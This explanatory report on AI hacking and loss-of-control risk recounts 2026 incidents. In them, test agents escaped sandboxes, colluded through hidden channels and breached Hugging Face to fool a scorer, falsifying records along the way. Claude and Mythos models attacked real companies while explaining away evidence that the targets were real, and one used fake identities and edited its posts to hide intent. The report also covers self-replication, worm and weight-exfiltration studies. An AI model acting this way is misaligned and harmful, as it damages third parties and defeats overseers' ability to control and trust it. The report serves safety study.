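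Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, from 28 July 2026, described an attack that the model Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found on HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist future quantum computers. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, using about $100,000 worth of computing, and it effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery endangered no one, and it kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

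On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. They told the US government first, and they are withholding which methods are affected and how the attacks work. Both companies said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. Britain's NCSC confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Bloomingbit, citing the Financial Times, reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a method common in online finance.

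It is too early to tell how much practical access these weaknesses would give an attacker. A mathematical shortcut can make an attack a million times faster and still leave it too slow to carry out. But both companies made their discoveries while testing unreleased models, so for a time each knew something about the internet's defences that the public, and presumably most governments, did not. A misaligned model could have found such a weakness and concealed it from its developer, though there is no evidence that this happened.

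### People who use AI to break in

Criminals and spies already use AI against real networks. In November 2025, Anthropic described what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign carried out largely by AI. It believed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code agent to target about thirty organisations and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for a few important decisions.

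People chose the targets and wanted the information, so this was misuse rather than an AI acting for itself. It is still relevant to the second premise because it shows an agent doing most of the work of an intrusion outside a laboratory. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* concluded that a general-purpose model with ordinary security tools can do much of the work of an advanced intrusion team. But Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, mistakes that would have hampered it without supervision.

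A year later, Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks in several sectors since September 2026. None of them exploited new kinds of weakness. Attackers mostly used software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. AI let them attack faster, more persistently and on a larger scale, at a lower cost.

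These attackers therefore seem to be well behind the best models in the tests. This is only limited reassurance for defenders, because attackers can evidently still get into many organisations through ordinary weaknesses.

### Stealth, long campaigns and intent

Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* assessed earlier models and judged that AI could not yet carry out a fully autonomous intrusion. The models struggled in messy, open-ended environments and depended on people for their main objectives. Zero Energy suggests that models have since overcome much of their difficulty with such environments, at least when nobody is trying to stop them.

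The little public evidence available suggests that AI systems have improved much less at stealth than at breaking in. In Irregular's set of smaller challenges, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. METR had also found early in 2026 that agents were weak at stealth. An intruder with a 50% chance of setting off an alarm at each of several steps would probably not stay hidden for long.

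However, detecting an attack only helps if somebody responds in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy would fit into one night, and a company without night staff might not read the alerts until morning. AISI's tests can't show how an attack would go against defenders who fight back, because none of its published range results include them.

Long campaigns are also poorly tested. GPT-6 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for less than two days, whereas an AI trying to build up resources might have to keep control of many machines for months while their owners updated software, changed passwords and replaced equipment. Irregular's CyScenarioBench comes somewhat closer, because its multi-stage attacks require the model to plan and recover from failures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

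Whether 59% is good enough depends on what the AI needs. Suppose that it has a 59% chance against each of five networks, and that the outcomes are independent. If its plan requires all five, it will succeed only about 7% of the time:

0.59⁵ ≈ 0.07

If any one of them will do, it will succeed almost 99% of the time:

1 − 0.41⁵ ≈ 0.99

Real outcomes would not be independent, since a warning from the first victim might protect the others. Still, an AI that needed only computers to run on would have a much better chance of success than one that had to take over a particular set of power companies.

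The models in these tests attacked because people told them to, so their scores don't measure whether a model would attack for its own purposes. OpenAI has tried to measure this separately, with a test based on the Hugging Face hack. The test gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left the surrounding security systems exposed as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked those systems in 56% of the simulated tests, while GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at hacking, never did.

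A more skilled model can therefore be less likely to break the rules, at least during tests. OpenAI warns that having no failures in tests like this does not mean the model is reliable in every setting, partly because models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

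## What happened when AI agents reached real systems in 2026?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked real organisations or people during tests of the agents' hacking skills. The testers had told the agents to attack other targets. These incidents are the most direct evidence so far that a skilled AI can gain unauthorised access to real systems, because a simulated network can only suggest how an agent would perform against a working company.

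In April, Mythos Preview broke out of a sandbox at a tester's request, which was evidence that it could escape but not that it was inclined to. The events of that summer happened without any such request.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which stores and shares AI models and datasets for other developers, while taking the ExploitGym benchmark. In this benchmark, each agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI ran the agents with some of the usual safeguards switched off, in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet.

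OpenAI attributes most of the attack to an internal research model, which it had trained to work persistently and to collaborate with other agents. Only a small number of staff used this model, and the company never intended to release it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimate that about 95% of the agents involved ran on this model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

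The trouble began with tasks that the agents could not solve. ExploitGym unintentionally includes some flaws that can't be exploited in the way the task requires. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These were 22% of the benchmark, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and those with impossible tasks started looking for other ways to pass.

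On 8 July, agents used a zero-day in one of OpenAI's internal services to reach the internet. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them apart, but some discovered they could leave messages where others would see them. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of the first message, agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, which led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they got the answer and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they had.

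About 700 agents took part in a breach of Hugging Face's systems. They obtained working logins on 10 July and were running their own commands on the company's servers the next day. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to administrative access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers, the machines behind the company's live service. They also read private data and downloaded four private collections of code.

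At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and suspected an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose it was. It announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

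On 19 July, an alarm about unusual activity inside OpenAI led its staff to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face passwords among the files their agents had collected, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI recognised its agents' activity nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and a week after the attack had ended. It made its role public on 21 July.

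Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier warnings. Agents in training had begun leaving each other notes in May, and some had reached the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the internal service they were using to communicate. The next day, investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI fixed the flaw that had allowed this and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the events that led to the attack.

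The repair also wiped the agents' messages. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the incident responders had not realised the agents had built a communication network. They fixed the security flaw but did not address the behaviour that had led the agents to find it.

A separate incident finally set off the alarm on 19 July. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* describes how agents that had not attacked Hugging Face reused access left behind by earlier agents and became administrators of one of OpenAI's computing clusters. OpenAI reports that these agents ran on a different unreleased model from the same family as Astra. This incident may matter more to the capability route than the attack on Hugging Face, because an AI that wanted to take over its developer's data centre might begin in the same way. However, the cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents worked, and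 administering it is well short of controlling the chips that run OpenAI's models.

OpenAI traces some of this behaviour to training. Training sometimes rewarded models for answers they got by tampering with systems outside their task, which reinforced the habit. During one of the internal research model's training runs, this kind of probing became more common, and agents shared data with each other without permission much more often. OpenAI had trained the model to persist and cooperate, and had sometimes rewarded it for ignoring limits, without intending to teach it to break out of sandboxes.

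OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems in the same benchmark. This result is more reassuring about the products customers use than about models inside the company, where staff may run them without those protections, as they did here.

### A German wiki

Another case began before the attack on Hugging Face but became public only in September. According to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI agents started posting on 24 May on a dormant German wiki for software developers. A human moderator noticed and cleaned up the pages on 2 June. The agents came back in much greater numbers and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. When they noticed that the moderator was deleting their pages, they started making backup copies. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly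 hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that the agents made more than 15,000 edits in total and used the site to exchange tactics and ways of evading restrictions.

This was closer to vandalism than to a break-in, but the agents kept using somebody else's website while its moderator was trying to remove their work. That is a small example of the persistence a longer campaign would need.

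OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the story only after Reuters had published it. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained that it had regarded the wiki episode as another instance of misalignment it had already documented, but the Hugging Face attack as a security breach. Under that policy, an AI could misbehave on other people's systems without the public hearing of it if it didn't break into them, so the list of known incidents is probably incomplete.

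### What outside investigators learned

The investigation by Wijk and colleagues is the main independent account of the attack on Hugging Face. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited written reasoning.

The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the investigators found that between three and six agents briefly considered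 alerting a human, but none did. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions, apparently to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

Karnofsky's argument assumed that AIs would work together, and this case provides some evidence that they can. Over a thousand agents cooperated without instructions from any person. They divided up the work, passed unfinished projects to agents with more time left, and developed rules for sharing tools. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those given while it was active. But the agents also duplicated work and had conflicts, and they never found a general way to fool the scorer, which was their main aim. They were also unusually likely to cooperate, because nearly all of them were copies of one model that OpenAI had trained to collaborate. Agents from rival companies might not trust each other so readily.

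The investigation had serious limits. OpenAI chose the dates, so the researchers saw almost nothing before 7 July or after 13 July and did not examine the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether the agents would have done something worse. The researchers could not run the main model themselves because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

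The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These assistants made mistakes and often accepted the attackers' point of view. One failed to make clear that a plainly deceptive action was deceptive, and a second, asked to check, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem. The researchers noticed no deliberate lies but were not confident that they would have caught them. The dates and the number of messages are fairly reliable, but the claims about the agents' goals are less so because they depend on the agents' own written reasoning and on AI systems that selected and summarised it.

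### Anthropic, Meta and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations.

Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills, had built the test environments. A misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left them connected to the internet, so the models did not have to escape. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access and was asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data, but it wasn't told where it was allowed to look. It got in using basic methods, without needing to discover any complex flaws.

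Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose name matched that of a fictional target. It copied passwords and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it recognised that the company was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.
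- **Claude Mythos 5** published malicious software that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used what it found there to get further into that company's infrastructure. Early on, it had recognised that doing this on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
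- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later realised that the target was real and stopped.

Anthropic began the review on 23 July and found all three incidents the next day, but the earliest dated from April. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything. A fourth case, from January, came to light in August. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic's first search had missed this intrusion for technical reasons, and it went unrecognised for about seven months. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

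Meta announced a similar incident in early August. The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* reports that one of Meta's models hacked another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access. The Information identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. Irregular said the attack was not sophisticated and did not involve a sandbox escape, according to IBM's *AI hacking tests exposed enterprise security problem*. Irregular has an obvious interest in how people judge the incident, but its description matches Anthropic's account of similar cases.

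One contractor's mistakes contributed to all of the Anthropic and Meta cases, so the cases are not entirely independent. They are weak evidence that AI can break out of a well-built sandbox, but good evidence that real organisations can fail to notice an AI intruder even when it uses ordinary methods. An AI looking for computers to use could benefit both from mistakes like the contractor's and from organisations failing to notice it.

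### AISI's test

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, to see what they could do with the resources a human attacker would have. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents went beyond the test and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

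In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the volunteer who approved changes. The volunteer refused. When someone publicly questioned the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind.

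AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. A security alert revealed it on 28 July, and AISI stopped every run within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not watching the agents while they worked.

In several runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible unless the agent went beyond the task's limits. The agents at OpenAI were in a similar situation, which suggests that frustration with an unsolvable task, to the extent that a model can be frustrated, is a common cause. But it can't be the whole explanation, because agents sometimes went beyond the limits even when they had everything they needed.

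Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. In Anthropic's own review, the rate of break-ins was tiny:

6 ÷ 141,006 ≈ 0.004%

The two rates measure different things. Anthropic counted only runs in which Claude got into a real organisation's systems, whereas AISI also counted failed attempts. AISI gave every agent an internet connection, while many of Anthropic's agents may never have found one. Neither rate measures how often agents would attack outsiders during ordinary work, when nobody has asked them to hack anything.

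### The attacks compared

| Case | Was containment broken or absent? | Did the model know the target was real? | Did it seek anything beyond its task? | Did it copy itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Broken | Yes, and agents knew it was off limits | Mainly a passing score, but also to help other agents | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Absent by mistake | Yes, eventually | No | No |
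| Claude Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | Absent by mistake | It saw strong signs and explained them away | No | No |
| Anthropic's research model | Absent by mistake | Only late in the run, and then it stopped | No | No |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Absent by mistake | Not yet studied in depth | No | None reported |
| AISI's agents, mainly Mythos 5 | Internet open on purpose; sandbox not broken | Unclear | No | None reported |
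| Meta's model | Absent by mistake | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None reported |

Only the OpenAI agents had to overcome a barrier to get out. None of the models is known to have pursued power for its own sake, and several could have reached their goal without accessing a real company's systems.

However, an agent doesn't need grand aims to do some of the things that a takeover would require. Mythos 5 tried to find money for something it needed for its attack, failed, and found a free alternative. OpenAI's agents collected passwords, kept a foothold on other people's machines and left behind access that later agents used. The agents did all of this to get a test result. Their behavior fits the argument that money, access and staying active are useful for almost any goal, although these agents sought them only for as long as their tasks lasted.

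### Misalignment or operational failure?

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.) The models had been told to attack and that they had no internet access, so they had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest model was the one that stopped.

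Anthropic revised this view less than six weeks later in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company regrets having relied so much on what Claude said it believed, and it now sees two kinds of misalignment in the incidents. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

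The evidence comes mostly from experiments on the transcripts. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The researchers then restarted the model partway through the incident and edited the evidence to make a simulation less plausible. Mythos 5 admitted that harm was more likely, but attacked anyway. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous.

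The model that had stopped on its own usually carried on with the attack when Anthropic reran it from different points in the incident, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and attacked much less often when the researchers added them.

AISI reached similar conclusions about its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked when, if asked directly, it would say that the attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar results, although the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. The paper recommends that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even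 when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

Newer models seem to behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of one incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or a greater awareness of being tested. Another simulation can't easily settle this.

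The two explanations are compatible, because operational mistakes explain how the models reached real companies and misalignment helps explain why they kept going. Anthropic still maintains that the incidents did not involve a new kind of misalignment, and says it found no hidden goals, coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight. These findings make the incidents less alarming than OpenAI's.

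### How close was it to a takeover?

The most quoted judgement of the Hugging Face attack comes from Cotra, one of the investigators, who wrote that it felt more than halfway to a "full-blown AI takeover". Platformer's column brought the quote to a wide audience but left out the beginning of the sentence. In the original post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra compares the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, when typically a single agent altered a test so that it would pass.

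Cotra's scale runs from those small acts of cheating to an AI takeover. It measures how many agents take part, how well they cooperate, how ambitious and long-term their misaligned goals are, and how much they deceive people. Cotra is therefore not giving a 50% probability of takeover, or claiming that the agents had half of the abilities they would need. The attack was a very large jump on this scale. Cotra thinks another jump like it could motivate agents to set up a hidden, lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, and expects them to be capable of this by about the end of February 2027.

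In Cotra's scenario, the agents would then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring and gradually gain control of its research. This is a possible route to takeover, but an incident can get halfway along it with the harder steps still to come. In the real incident, OpenAI had started the agents itself, and they had no long-term plans. They also didn't try very hard to avoid human attention, though Cotra thinks they easily could have. The scenario starts as the capability route, but its last step also relies on economic dependence. Cotra imagines that governments and militaries may by then depend fully on the company's AI systems, which would let the agents seize "hard power".

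The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, thinks that talk of swarms makes the attack sound more mysterious than it was, and calls the explanation "relatively mundane". This is a useful warning against treating 1,200 copies of a model as a new form of life, but Hugging Face faced the same intrusion whatever the explanation. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, by contrast finds the agents' apparent selflessness frightening in *Import AI 471*, because it would make them hard to fight. Platformer reports that Clark also worries that AI systems may be better than people at coordinating, as well as much faster.

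The biggest uncertainty is what happened in the days after 12 July, when other agents took over the OpenAI cluster. In a passage that Platformer quotes, Patel argues that the public evidence does not rule out that agents set up a lasting rogue deployment during this time or even copied their own weights out of the company. Patel doubts that they did either, reasoning that the consequences would be obvious by now. That is a reasonable guess, but it assumes that a copied model would soon do something people noticed.

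## Could an AI copy itself out and keep running?

Patel worried that OpenAI's agents might have copied their own weights to a place OpenAI couldn't reach. The argument's third premise depends on something like this being possible, because an AI has to turn a break-in into lasting resources, and copies of itself outside its developer's control would be among the most useful.

Sourbut (2026) warns in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that people who use phrases like "rogue AI" loosely misunderstand each other. AI systems have already broken into other people's computers and out of their own sandboxes, but Sourbut describes a full escape as still hypothetical. The table separates four achievements that are easy to confuse.

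| Achievement | Public evidence by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Leaving a sandbox | OpenAI's agents did it in July 2026 |
| Copying some model's files to another machine and running them there | Several laboratory demonstrations, on poorly defended machines |
| Exfiltrating a frontier model's own weights | No known case, though models have tried in staged tests |
| Surviving outside for months | No known case; one experimental program spread around a laboratory network for a week at a time |

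A model that leaves its sandbox can reach other systems, but it still runs on the same machines. The agents that Wijk and colleagues investigated ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, but nobody has reported that the agents' weights left OpenAI. If the weights stayed there, OpenAI could have stopped every agent by turning off its own machines.

### The idea and the first tests

METR gave the first detailed account of the danger in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, credit it with treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. An AI would need both abilities, because its copies would lose even the hardware they paid for once somebody noticed them, and they would stay few if they couldn't get more.

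In "Rogue Replication Timeline", a scenario that modifies *AI 2027*, self-replicating AI systems emerge and spread from mid-2026. The attack on Hugging Face happened that summer, but no self-sustaining population of AI systems has come to light since.

In 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues. The tasks cover obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights, installing copies on new hardware and keeping them there for long periods. Black and colleagues found that the five models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but could do many of the steps involved and were improving rapidly.

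The strongest result was less impressive than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but this score counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts works. A model that failed 93% of the time would still pass, if its attempts were independent:

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52

RepliBench also tested each skill separately, so a model could do well on most of the tasks and still be unable to perform them in sequence, where each step depends on the result of the previous one.

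### The May 2026 study

In a Palisade Research study, Air and colleagues told an agent to break into a server and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software the model needs to act as an agent. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. Earlier researchers had given the agent access to the second machine from the start. In one such study, a model with 32 billion parameters (weights) succeeded 70% of the time.

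Four of the models were open-weight Qwen models, which copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models ran on their developers' computers and had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of the largest Qwen model.

| Model | Whose weights it copied | Successful runs, excluding refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 0 of 25 |
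| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 85 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) |

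The 81% result shows that Opus 4.6 could break into a weak server and install a large model there. It did not copy itself, but it would need these skills to do so if it ever obtained its own weights.

Most of the progress was in getting the copy working after the break-in. Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server in every run in which it didn't refuse, but usually failed to get the copy working. Three months later, Opus 4.6 was slightly less successful at gaining control but five times as successful overall.

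Leaving out refusals is reasonable when testing ability, but it makes the models look more willing than they were. The largest Qwen model refused in 62% of its first set of runs and GPT-5.4 in 56%. The rates without refusals are more relevant to the capability route, since an AI copying itself on its own initiative would not refuse to do so.

Copies could also make further copies. In the most elaborate demonstration, Air and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy copied itself to one in Finland, and the copy in Finland copied itself to one in India. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the model had to find a different flaw at each stage. The last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment.

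That was a single successful chain. In a more controlled version with the largest Qwen model, where the researchers' software started each new round, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. If the stages were independent, an unbroken chain of three would happen about once in a thousand tries:

0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001

This makes replication look harder than it might be, because a copy that fails can try again somewhere else. The number of copies grows if each one produces more than one other, on average, before somebody removes it. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts to replace itself (1 ÷ 0.06). Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts might fit into a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies to detect an intrusion, which would give a copy more than enough time to replace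 itself.

The copy would still need enough suitable targets, and the study gives much less reason for alarm on this point. Each server had one easy flaw, lacked the protective layers common on real servers, and stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. The researchers told the agent which machine to attack and supplied machines with enough specialised chips and disk space, which only a small fraction of internet servers have. Air and colleagues think that finding such machines that are also reachable and open to attack would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

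An AI acting on its own initiative would also have to exfiltrate or recreate its weights, and the most capable models may need specialised equipment and much more hardware than the Qwen models do. It would also need a reason to try. Models have made such attempts in tests, but usually in response to a particular trigger. In one 2024 experiment, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to exfiltrate its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the models' success rate on replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

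Security experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were also sceptical, mainly because of the size of the models. Moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably look suspicious. Watkins, one of the experts, said that self-replication by something as powerful as Mythos was "not currently feasible" because of the resources it would require. The size objection is a good one for frontier models, but it is weaker for a model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one chip, or at companies that do AI work and routinely move files this large.

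### Worms and smart ovens

A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built an experimental worm that uses an open-weight model to work out a separate attack for each machine. The worm runs the model on computers it has already taken over, so whoever released it would pay nothing for each new infection. An AI company couldn't stop the worm by closing an account, because the worm doesn't use any company's service.

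Guan and colleagues ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it spread to an average of 20.4 machines (about 62%) and reached up to seven generations. It also exploited three flaws that became public after its model's training data ended, so it was not relying only on memorised information.

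A week is much longer than the chain in Air and colleagues' study lasted, but the network was deliberately vulnerable and the researchers did not try to make the worm stealthy. The experiment is therefore better evidence that AI can adapt to unfamiliar machines than that it can stay hidden. Ordinary measures such as dividing up networks, installing fixes and isolating infected machines still stop this kind of worm from spreading. There were fewer copies of the model than the 20.4 infections, because some of the captured machines served only as bases for further attacks.

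The worm still needed some machines with powerful chips. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at Anthropic, asked whether a small model could manage without them. They tested models on cheap internet-connected hardware of the kind found in smart ovens and television boxes. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them.

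The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could do the whole sequence in simplified tests. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match this by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and thought small self-replicating models might be possible soon afterwards.

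Such a population would be hard to shut down because it would have no centre, but it might take days to double. If it doubled every three days unimpeded, one copy would become a million in about two months (20 doublings). In practice, it would run out of vulnerable devices, or their makers would fix the flaws.

The evidence for replication is strongest for small models whose weights are already public, because anyone can copy them and they can run almost anywhere. These models are also the least able to use replication for a takeover. A million copies of a 9-billion-parameter model would be a serious nuisance, and perhaps worse if they could damage the devices they ran on, but they would be poor candidates for taking over the world. The most skilled models are much larger, and their developers guard the weights.

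### Is the whole still harder than the parts?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio and colleagues published in February, concluded that loss of control would require AI systems to combine several abilities in sequence, over long periods and in the real world, and that "this level of integration and robustness is beyond current systems." Agents still consistently failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. They also struggled with practical obstacles, such as the identity checks that companies make before renting out computing power.

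Later results weaken part of this judgement. Air and colleagues showed in May that a single agent could break into a machine and install a working copy of itself, which could then do the same. The attack on Hugging Face showed that agents could keep up a complicated operation against a real company for days. The identity checks at rental companies also block only one of the ways to get hardware, because an agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to rent one.

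METR judged in early 2026 that agents could not keep a rogue deployment running inside an AI company against a determined effort to remove it. GPT-6 Astra was barely better at evading detection than its predecessor. No published experiment has tested whether a frontier model can copy its own weights onto well-defended systems and keep running for months.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) repeated that current capabilities were insufficient for a loss of control, but it cited the February report for this, so it isn't a second, more recent assessment.

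In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the three scores, so a very low score on any one keeps the combined score low. The combined scores correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models pursued a harmful goal and escaped a monitor's notice in 400 simulated cases. Capability alone did not explain the differences between models. In November, Huang and colleagues still described loss of control as a failure that "has not yet fully materialised". The models they tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were well behind the best ones by then, and the monitor was older still, so the study is more useful for working out how to measure the risk than for judging how large it is now.

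### Guarding the weights

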